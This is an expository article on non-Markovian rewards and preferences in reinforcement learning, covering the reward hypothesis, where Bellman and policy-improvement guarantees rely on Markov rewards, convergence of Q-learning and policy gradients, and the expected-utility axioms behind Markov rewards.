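# Non-Markovian rewards and preferences in reinforcement learning

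## Markov decision processes, rewards and preferences over trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The program, or agent, observes its situation, chooses an action, and receives a new situation and a number, the reward. Over many rounds, it changes its choices to collect more total reward. Developers use this method to train robots and to fine-tune chatbots on people's ratings of the answers.

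Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that each reward depends only on the latest step, but many ordinary goals break that assumption. For example, a pill helps a patient who has not taken one in the past eight hours but may harm one who has, and nothing in the present scene shows whether he has taken one. A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on earlier events that the current state does not record. Researchers study which results of the theory still hold for such rewards, and for goals given as preferences between outcomes rather than as rewards.

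### States, returns and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. Some versions let the reward depend on $s'$ as well. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine these probabilities and rewards, so knowing the earlier past adds nothing. Whether this holds depends more on how the modeller describes the world than on the world itself. For example, a state containing only a photograph of a ball in flight is not Markov, because the photograph does not show the ball's velocity. A state containing both position and velocity is approximately Markov, since together they nearly determine where the ball will be a moment later.

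A history is the sequence of states and actions so far. A trajectory is the history of a complete episode, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish, say one game or one conversation. If the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and $p_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, then the trajectory $\tau$ comes about with probability

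$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

To compare trajectories, the theory adds up their rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the return from step $t$ onward as

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. One can also interpret $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. A task of fixed and known length does not need discounting ($\gamma = 1$). In a task without end, a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite if the rewards are bounded.

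The value of a state under a policy, $V_\pi(s)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Since $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the value of a state is the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and many reinforcement learning algorithms use this recursion.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary memoryless policy takes only the current state as input, so it chooses actions with the same probabilities whenever that state recurs. A time-indexed memoryless policy also takes the step number, so it can act differently in the same state at different steps. A history-dependent policy takes everything that has happened so far. In a finite MDP with discounted rewards and no final step, at least one deterministic stationary memoryless policy is optimal. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian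 Rewards*, recall this classical result before dropping the assumption it depends on, that rewards are Markovian.

### The two-action task

Memory can matter even in a problem with one state and two steps. At each step the agent chooses action $a$ or action $b$. The outcome is worth 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match.

| First action | Second action | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | 0 |
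| $a$ | $b$ | 1 |
| $b$ | $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ | $b$ | 0 |

The last column gives the trajectory utility, a single number assigned to each whole trajectory. The agent aims to maximize its expected value. A trajectory utility need not be a sum over steps.

A stationary memoryless policy that chooses $a$ with probability $p$ at each step earns $2p(1-p)$ on average. This is 0 if the policy always chooses the same action, and at most $1/2$, reached at $p = 1/2$. A time-indexed policy earns the full 1 by playing $a$ at the first step and $b$ at the second. The history-dependent rule "take the action not yet taken" also earns 1, even if an error replaces the first $a$ with $b$. The time-indexed policy would then play $b$ twice and earn 0. Standard algorithms that keep a single score for each action in each state end up with a stationary policy, so here they obtain at most half of the attainable utility.

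### Preferences over trajectories and over lotteries

The task could be defined without numbers, by saying only that $ab$ and $ba$ are equally good and that both are better than $aa$ and $bb$, which are equally bad. This is a preference relation over trajectories, which specifies for any two trajectories whether one is at least as good as the other.

When the environment or the policy is random, the agent chooses a probability distribution over trajectories, which economists call a lottery, rather than a single trajectory. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) therefore starts from a relation $\preceq$ between distributions, where $A \preceq B$ means that $B$ is at least as desirable as $A$. $B$ is strictly better, written $A \prec B$, if $A \preceq B$ but not $B \preceq A$. The two are equivalent,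 written $A \sim B$, if both $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq A$ hold. The mixture $\alpha A + (1-\alpha) B$ is the lottery that draws from $A$ with probability $\alpha$ and from $B$ otherwise. In a given environment, each policy produces one distribution over trajectories, so a ranking of distributions also ranks policies.

An order on trajectories does not determine an order on lotteries. Two patients may both prefer full recovery to partial recovery and partial recovery to none, but one may choose certain partial recovery over a coin flip between full recovery and none, while the other chooses the coin flip. The two-action task does not show this difference because it has only two grades of outcome, and the obvious way to rank its lotteries is by the chance of the better grade. Flipping a fair coin at each step gives each of the four trajectories probability one quarter, so under this ranking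 it ties with an even mixture of $aa$ and $ab$.

Any numerical score $\varphi$ for distributions defines a preference relation in which $A \preceq B$ exactly when $\varphi(A) \leq \varphi(B)$. Expected trajectory utility is one such score, but not every preference relation can be represented by an expected utility. Tasks that never end have no complete trajectories to rank, so they need another convention. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onward, its distribution over histories of each length is at least as good. They also define the relation without reference to an environment. People can have preferences about histories that the environment will never produce, and the environment only limits which distributions an agent can bring about.

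### Four situations that look alike

Gaon and Brafman's coffee robot is a simple example of a reward that depends on history. The robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state contains only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery in the same state sometimes earns a reward and sometimes does not. A learner that treats the reward as Markov may settle on always making coffee or never making it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes. The robot's transitions are still Markov.

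A non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) has Markov dynamics but a reward that depends on history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) defines NMRDPs and MDPs identically except for the reward function, which takes a finite sequence of states in an NMRDP and a single state in an MDP. In the paper's smallest example, a reward arrives only the first time a certain condition becomes true. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the condition has already held makes that reward Markov. Adding a summary of the history to the state in this way is called state augmentation.

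Dynamics can also depend on history, in which case the latest step is not enough to predict the next state. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a person talking to a chatbot. The actions are the chatbot's messages, the observations are the user's, and what the user writes next may depend on the whole conversation. A user who has already corrected the same mistake twice will respond differently the third time. The reward can still be Markov, such as one point for every reply under fifty words.

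When the state is partly observed, the world is Markov but the agent does not see all of it. Murphy describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. Many locations may have the same view of a door, and each may call for a different action. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on a hidden state. The ideal agent keeps a probability for every possible hidden state and updates these by Bayes' rule, but this computation is intractable in general for all but small problems.

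Memory helps the coffee robot more than it helps the agent in the maze. The robot's past observations determine whether a request is still open. Gaon and Brafman build on this determinism. For the broad class of rewards they treat, the missing variables change deterministically with the history, so the agent can always keep track of their exact values. The agent in the maze may remember everything it has observed and still be unable to work out where it is. However, if the robot hasn't been given the rule for the reward, it must first learn which past events count.

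Rewards can be Markov even when the agent does not observe them individually. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a setting where every step has its own Markov reward, but the agent learns only the sum for the whole trajectory. The agent is like a shopper who sees the total bill but not the individual prices, which do not depend on what else is in the basket. The best policy is the same as it would be if the agent observed every reward, but it is harder to find.

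A learner cannot easily tell this situation from a reward that truly depends on history, because both may give a single number at the end. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) classifies end-of-episode scores in general as non-Markovian. In the worst case, the number of trajectories an agent must try to recover the scoring rule grows exponentially with their length. The paper's method avoids this by assuming a Markov reward whose sum approximates the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) makes no such assumption. In its setting, a person sorts whole trajectories into a handful of grades, each grade may depend on the whole trajectory, and the best policy may need the history. The two papers differ in whether some step-by-step Markov reward adds up to the scores, and no such reward exists for the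 two-action task.

All these labels depend on how the state is defined. As Murphy observes, putting the entire past into the state makes any process Markov, but the state then grows with every step. Real tasks also combine these cases. For example, a user who rates a whole conversation once, at its end, reacts to everything said before and has intentions that the chatbot cannot see, and the rating may or may not split into a sum over replies.

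### The reward hypothesis

The assumption that ordinary Markov rewards suffice is called the reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. It states that every goal or purpose amounts to the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the modern field.

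Bowling and colleagues analyze the reward hypothesis phrase by phrase. They replace "goals and purposes" with a single preference relation over distributions of histories, which the hypothesis requires to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for every pair, either one option is preferred or the two are equally good. Being equally happy with an apple or a banana is consistent with completeness, but having no view on how justice compares with mercy is not. Transitivity means that if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$, which rules out cyclic preferences.

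Maximising expected value requires the separate assumption that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, regardless of their spread. An investor who gives up some average profit to make ruin less likely is not maximising expected profit, though she may be maximising the expectation of some other quantity. Whether such a quantity exists depends on whether her preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory.

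The "cumulative sum" asks for less than it seems to. Take any utility $u$ over histories, set it to 0 for the empty history, and let the reward for each new step $x$ after history $h$ be the change it makes:

$$r(x; h) = u(h \cdot x) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot x$ is the history $h$ with $x$ added at the end. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, whatever $u$ was. In the two-action task, with $u$ still at 0 after one action, the first step pays nothing and the second pays 1 if its action differs from the one before. The catch is that such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. The sum becomes a real restriction only together with the last assumption, that the reward depends on the latest step alone. The version of Bowling and colleagues also lets the discount factor vary with the step, so that one formula covers episodic tasks, discounted tasks and tasks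 where the average reward counts.

Whether a writer accepts the reward hypothesis depends on how many of these requirements they take it to include. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that no scalar, Markovian reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks, or modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or rejecting it, so their work is compatible with a proof that some tasks don't meet those conditions. The two-action task fails only the Markov condition, because whether a $b$ at the second step should earn 1 or 0 depends on the action before it. Its ranking is complete and transitive, expected utility orders its lotteries, and a reward with memory sums to the right total.

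## Where the standard guarantees use a Markov reward

Most of the standard theory relies on the Markov condition, which allows a proof to replace a history with its final state. The classical proofs typically do this twice, once for the reward of the current step and once for the value of the steps that follow.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Let $h_t$ be the history up to and including state $s_t$. Let $Q^*(h_t, a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ after that history and acts optimally from then on. Whatever the rewards depend on, these values satisfy

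$$Q^*(h_t,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(h_{t+1},a') \;\big|\; h_t, a\,\big].$$

The Bellman equation is the same recursion with states in place of histories:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The proof replaces the expected reward with $R(s,a)$ and the value after the longer history with $Q^*(s',a')$. Both substitutions assume that histories ending in the same state have the same expected future rewards. At the second step of the two-action task, $b$ is worth 1 after $a$ and 0 after $b$, so an equation with a single value for $b$ at step 2 cannot be correct for both histories.

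Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by starting from any table $Q$ and applying the right-hand side, written $T$, again and again. To prove that this converges, take two tables $Q$ and $Q'$ and apply $T$ to each. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$|TQ(s,a) - TQ'(s,a)| \le \gamma \max_{s',a'} |Q(s',a') - Q'(s',a')|.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the largest gap between the tables by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 rounds reduce it to under 1% of its original size. A map that shrinks distances like this is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem gives it exactly one fixed point. For an MDP, that point is the optimal Q-function, as *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) sets out in its convergence proof.

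The cancellation requires a Markov reward because $R(s,a)$ must be the same number in both expressions. Any fixed table of numbers meets this requirement. If someone fills the table with average rewards from a log of past behavior, value iteration still converges, but the answer may have little to do with the original task.

### The policy improvement theorem and a cycle

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy $\pi$ and improving it. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The policy improvement theorem concerns a new policy $\pi'$ whose action in every state satisfies $Q_\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge V_\pi(s)$. Such a policy is at least as good as $\pi$ from every state. The proof switches to $\pi'$ one step at a time:

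$$V_\pi(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_0 + \gamma V_\pi(s_1)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V_\pi(s_2)] \le \dots \le V_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

$V_\pi(s_1)$ is the value for an agent that reached $s_1$ by following $\pi$. The proof applies it to an agent that reached $s_1$ by following $\pi'$, which is valid as long as the future depends only on $s_1$.

In the two-action task, it causes a problem. Suppose a memoryless agent that knows the step number starts from the policy $(a,a)$, which has value 0.

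| Current policy | Value now | Value if only step 1 changes | Value if only step 2 changes | Value if both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,a)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(b,b)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from $(a,a)$, which is worth 0, changing the action at either step alone gains 1. Policy iteration makes both changes and arrives at $(b,b)$, which is also worth 0. The same calculation then leads back to $(a,a)$, and the cycle repeats forever. Each estimated gain is correct if the agent makes only that change, but the policy improvement theorem, which justifies making all such changes at once in an MDP, does not apply here.

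The problem arises because step 2 has no fixed reward table. If the policy plays $a$ at step 1 with probability $p$, action $a$ appears to have a reward of $1-p$ at step 2, and action $b$ a reward of $p$. Any change to the policy at step 1 therefore changes the rewards at step 2.

Changing one step at a time avoids this particular cycle, since a single change from $(a,a)$ reaches a policy with value 1. But it can get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for $aa$, 2 for $bb$ and 0 for the mixed pairs. Starting from $(a,a)$, either change alone lowers the value from 1 to 0, so the search stays at $(a,a)$ even though $(b,b)$ has value 2.

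We can treat this as a game in which every decision point is a player and all players share the same payoff. An equilibrium is then a policy that no player can improve alone. In Markov problems, the equilibria are exactly the optimal policies. *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) traces this result to work from the 1970s and 1980s. With the payoffs of 1 and 2, $(a,a)$ is an equilibrium but not optimal.

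The best memoryless policy is an equilibrium if a learner that finds it will stay there. Whether it is one depends on how the learner scores its actions. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the end of the episode and scores each action by the return that followed. A temporal-difference (TD) learner scores each action without waiting, using the immediate reward plus its current estimate for the next state. Pendrith and McGarity proved in *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains* (1998) that, for a general class of non-Markov problems, the optimal memoryless policies remain equilibria under Monte Carlo scoring without discounting. They are not guaranteed to be equilibria with discounting or TD scoring.

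The two-action task shows why TD scoring can fail. At the optimal policy $(a,b)$, Monte Carlo scoring gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$ at the first step. TD scoring gives both the same score, because both lead to the same state with the same estimate. The agent can then drift to $b$ at step 1, which makes $b$ the wrong choice at step 2.

### The existence of an optimal memoryless policy

Once $Q^*$ is a function of the state, choosing an action with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state gives an optimal stationary deterministic policy. This construction doesn't work when the best action depends on the history, because the optimal action values then depend on the history too.

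In the original two-action task, knowing the step number makes up for having no memory, because the agent chooses its own first action. Suppose instead that the environment picks the first action by flipping a fair coin and the agent chooses only the second. Every memoryless policy now earns 0.5 on average, even if it randomizes or uses the step number. An agent with one bit of memory can record the coin flip and earn 1.

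Without a sufficient state, the usual preference for simple policies is no longer justified. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, recall that random stationary policies can outperform deterministic ones, and that periodic policies, which cycle through several rules, can outperform stationary ones. Both happen in the original two-action task.

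### Regret and the number of states

The results so far concern what an agent eventually finds. Regret measures the cost of finding it, as the total value lost while learning compared with playing the best policy from the start. Consider a finite MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. Here Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a single algorithm achieves regret of order

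$$\min\left\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors, for every $K \ge 1$. This is the minimax rate, since an earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better on the hardest MDPs of that size. The term $HK$ is trivial, because $K$ episodes cannot pay more than $HK$ in total.

The same algorithm has a PAC guarantee that, with high probability, it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The March 2026 survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* still gives these rates as the baseline for finite MDPs. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$ (out of a possible 20), the formula gives 320,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. The older algorithm UCBVI has the same leading term, but its bound reaches the optimal rate only after about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, which is 32 million in this example.

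Murphy quotes a rate of $\sqrt{HSAT}$ for $T = HK$ total steps, which is smaller than Zhang and colleagues' rate by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Unlike Murphy's model, theirs lets the transition probabilities change from step to step, so the learner has $H$ times as many to estimate.

The bounds grow with $S$ because the learner pools its data. It treats every visit to the same state and action at the same step as another sample from one reward distribution, so it has only $SAH$ distributions to learn. With a history-dependent reward, one pool mixes samples from several distributions. When a coin decides the first action, the pool for $b$ at step 2 contains equal numbers of ones and zeros, and more data doesn't help the learner choose an action. In this example, a memoryless learner earns 0.5 less per episode than the one-bit policy however long it plays, so its regret grows in proportion to $K$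 instead of $\sqrt{K}$.

### Putting the whole history in the state

Any reward is Markov if the state contains the whole history. In a task with fixed-length episodes, using this state restores every theorem above. The Bellman equation becomes the recursion over histories, policy improvement works again, and the optimal policy is memoryless in the enlarged state. This also takes little computation in the two-action task, because the agent only decides after the empty history, $a$, or $b$.

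The number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are $(10 \times 4)^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$. Every step makes the history longer, so none occurs twice within an episode, and one recurs in a later episode only if the whole sequence repeats. The regret bound still holds, but it improves on the trivial $HK$ only after more than $10^{32}$ episodes. In a task that never ends, no history ever recurs, so a method that relies on repeated visits to a state cannot learn anything. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, call this growth the curse of history.

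A cleverer algorithm could avoid only part of this data requirement. The transitions still depend on only 10 states, so the agent can learn them from ordinary amounts of data, but learning the reward may take far more. Suppose one secret sequence of 20 actions earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. There are $4^{20}$ sequences, about $10^{12}$, and each failure rules out only one. If every sequence is equally likely to be the secret one, any algorithm needs about 550 billion episodes on average to find it. The full-history reduction therefore resolves the objection in principle, but learning from a reasonable number of episodes requires a reward with more structure, such as one that a small memory can track.

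### What Q-learning and TD learning converge to

Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ without a model of the environment. After each step it moves one entry of its table toward a new target, with step size $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Watkins proved that the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values in an MDP. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the usual conditions: the step sizes shrink toward zero at a suitable rate, and the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. The Markov assumption ensures that, for a given table, the expected target depends only on $s$ and $a$, so the errors in the sampled targets average out.

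*Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Q-learning can fail to converge on very simple non-Markov problems. It recommends methods that evaluate the policy they are running and use returns close to Monte Carlo. If the agent gathers its data with a fixed exploration policy, however, the averages over that data often settle, and so does Q-learning. Hyde and Santos's claim that without Markov transitions and rewards "expectations have no stable solution" is therefore too strong as a general statement.

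*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) gives a precise version of this, stated in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. For each state-action pair, the theorem requires the average observed cost to approach some number $C^*(s,a)$ and the frequencies of next states to approach some distribution $P^*(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The step size must shrink with the number of visits to the pair. The deviations from $C^*(s,a)$ only have to cancel in the long run, whereas in an MDP each observed cost has the right mean given the past. Under these conditions, the Q-table converges to the solution of the Bellman equation with $C^*$ and $P^*$ in place of the true costs and transitions.

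That solution can be misleading. In the two-action task, suppose the exploration policy plays $a$ at step 1 in nine episodes out of ten and tries both actions at step 2. The average reward at step 2 converges to 0.1 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$. Without discounting, the table also gives 0.9 to both actions at step 1, since they lead to the same state. The greedy policy therefore plays $b$ at step 2 and has to break a tie at step 1. It earns 1 if it picks $a$ there and 0 if it picks $b$, never the predicted 0.9. If the exploration policy instead plays $a$ first in only one episode out of ten, the two averages at step 2 swap. An agent that keeps adjusting its exploration to its latest estimates may therefore keep changing the values it is trying to estimate.

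Two results from 2026 extend this picture. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, replaces the table with a weighted sum of features of the state, as one must when there are too many states to list. He proves that TD(0), the simplest TD method for evaluating a fixed policy, converges under these conditions:

- Long-run averages over states, actions and costs settle to a single limit.
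- The influence of the past fades fast enough.
- The features are bounded and linearly independent, and the costs are bounded too.
- The step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

A reward that always depends on the first action violates the condition on long-run averages, because the average then differs between runs.

The limit approximates the solution of an artificial MDP, which Kara calls the stationary regime MDP. Its costs and transitions are the long-run averages under the policy that produced the data. The error relative to this MDP's true values is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the smallest error the features allow, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. At $\beta = 0.99$, the multiplier is 100. Kara points out that this does not establish how far the limit is from the policy's value in the real, non-Markov process.

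He bounds that distance only for POMDPs in which the agent remembers the last $N$ observations and actions. The bound depends on filter stability, which measures how closely two observers come to agree if they start with different beliefs about the hidden state and then see the same $N$ observations. The coffee robot is a hard case for such a bound because, if the last $N$ observations contain neither a request nor a delivery, two observers who disagreed about whether a request was open will still disagree.

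Kara finds no general convergence guarantee for Q-learning with features, just as there is none in ordinary MDPs. He identifies three cases in which it does converge. The first is when the features represent the costs and transitions of the artificial MDP exactly. The second is when the exploration policy covers the features well enough compared with every greedy policy, which for $\beta$ near 1 requires the two kinds of policy to be close. The third is when the features only sort states and actions into bins, which makes the method tabular again.

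In *Adaptive Agent Design*, Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026) let the agent compress its history into a finite internal state and run soft Q-learning on that state. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum in the update with a smooth version, $\tau \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s',a')/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the final policy is. The environment may depend on the whole past in any way, and the model covers history-dependent rewards if each observation includes the latest reward. They prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 if the process is stationary and ergodic under the exploration policy and every pair of internal state and action has positive probability. Sinha and colleagues proved a similar theorem for POMDPs in 2025.

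The temperature lowers the value by at most $\tau \log|A| / (1-\gamma)$, which the designer can make small. With $\tau = 0.01$, four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is about 1.4, while returns can reach 100 if rewards go up to 1. The loss from compressing the history is more serious, and Velicheti and colleagues note that a general non-Markov environment lacks the structure needed to bound it. These theorems establish that learning converges, but there is no general answer to how good the resulting policy is for an arbitrary history-dependent reward.

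### The policy gradient identity

Policy gradient methods avoid the artificial MDP because they work directly with the value of whole trajectories. Let the policy $\pi_\theta$ have adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $u(\tau)$ be any trajectory utility. The objective is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, u(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[u(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

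The last step uses the product formula for $p(\tau)$. Its logarithm is a sum, and the terms for the starting state and the transitions drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. The derivation treats the utility as a single number and never splits it into rewards, so the identity holds for any trajectory utility. It also holds for policies with memory if the history replaces $s_t$. An agent can estimate the gradient by running episodes, without knowing the transition probabilities. Baxter and Bartlett, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, use a related estimate to train stochastic policies in partially observed problems from a single long run.

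To reduce noise, many algorithms multiply each term by only the rewards that come after action $a_t$. This is still valid for history-dependent rewards, because an action cannot change rewards the agent has already received. Other algorithms bring the Markov assumption back by replacing the observed return with a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$. For a history-dependent reward, that estimate again averages over different pasts, so the gradient can point in the wrong direction.

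Even an exact gradient guarantees only local improvement. In the two-action task, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of playing $a$ at steps 1 and 2. The value is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, and its slopes are $1-2q$ in $p$ and $1-2p$ in $q$. At $p = q = 0.9$, the value is 0.18 and both slopes are $-0.8$. Small equal steps from there lower both probabilities together until they reach 0.5, where the value is 0.5 and both slopes are zero. The agent no longer cycles between $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$, but it has stopped at half the maximum value. Here a little sampling noise is enough to push $p$ and $q$ apart, after which the gradient leads to a policy worth 1.

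Noise helps less if $aa$ has reward 1, $bb$ has reward 2 and the mixed pairs have reward 0. The slope of the expected reward is $3q - 2$ in $p$ and $3p - 2$ in $q$. Both are positive at $p = q = 0.9$, so the gradient leads to $(a,a)$, and small random errors will not move the agent to $(b,b)$, which has twice the reward.

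## The axioms that make a preference expressible as reward

The guarantees that rely on a Markov reward apply only to goals that such a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward represents a preference relation over lotteries on finite histories if and only if the relation satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The fifth relates the value of a history to the value of what remains after its first step, and the two-action task violates it.

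### Four axioms and a reward with memory

Write $A \succeq B$ if lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$. Completeness and transitivity make this relation a ranking of all lotteries, which may contain ties. The other two axioms concern mixtures. Independence requires that, for all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succeq B \iff pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C.$$

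Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and you can flip one of two coins with the same chance of heads. Both give you chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gives you an apple and the second gives you a banana. Independence requires you to prefer the first coin, however biased the coins are.

Continuity requires that if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, then some probability $p$ makes the mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ exactly as good as $B$. For example, if someone ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate, then some weighted coin flip between the apple and the chocolate must be as good to them as getting the banana for sure.

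Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a relation satisfies these four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ ranks lotteries by their expected utility. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct $u$. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. If the banana is as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, its utility is 0.7. Independence lets us replace the banana with that gamble wherever it appears, so every lottery reduces to a gamble between the apple and the chocolate. The function $u$ is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

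When the outcomes are histories, $u$ is a trajectory utility. The first four axioms are therefore enough to express the preference as an expected sum of rewards, where the reward at each step is the change in $u$, but those rewards may depend on the whole history.

### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom concerns strength of preference, which lotteries can express without numbers. Suppose $A$ beats $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $C$ beats $D$. In terms of utility, $u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,(u(C) - u(D))$. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $1+\alpha$ turns each side into the expected utility of a mixture, so the same claim becomes

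$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}C.$$

Now let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery that puts $t$ in front of whatever history $A$ produces. Temporal γ-indifference requires each step $t$ to have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

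In other words, putting $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by $\gamma(t)$. The factor may depend on $t$ but not on the futures. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ and the two futures are equally likely, the agent does not care which one $t$ precedes, even if one is far better than the other.

The Markov reward theorem states that a relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are functions $r$ and $\gamma$ of a single step such that expected utility represents the relation, the empty history $\varepsilon$ has utility 0, and

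$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The proof uses the utility $u$ given by the first four axioms, shifted so that $u(\varepsilon) = 0$. We define $r(t)$ as $u(t)$, the utility of the one-step history $t$. Taking $A = h$ and $B = \varepsilon$ in the fifth axiom and multiplying through by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives $u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. Since $u(\varepsilon) = 0$, this is the recursion. Conversely, the recursion implies $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,(u(A) - u(B))$, which is the fifth axiom.

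Unrolling the recursion over a history gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \dots$, which is the usual discounted return if $\gamma$ is constant. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the special case of constant $\gamma$.

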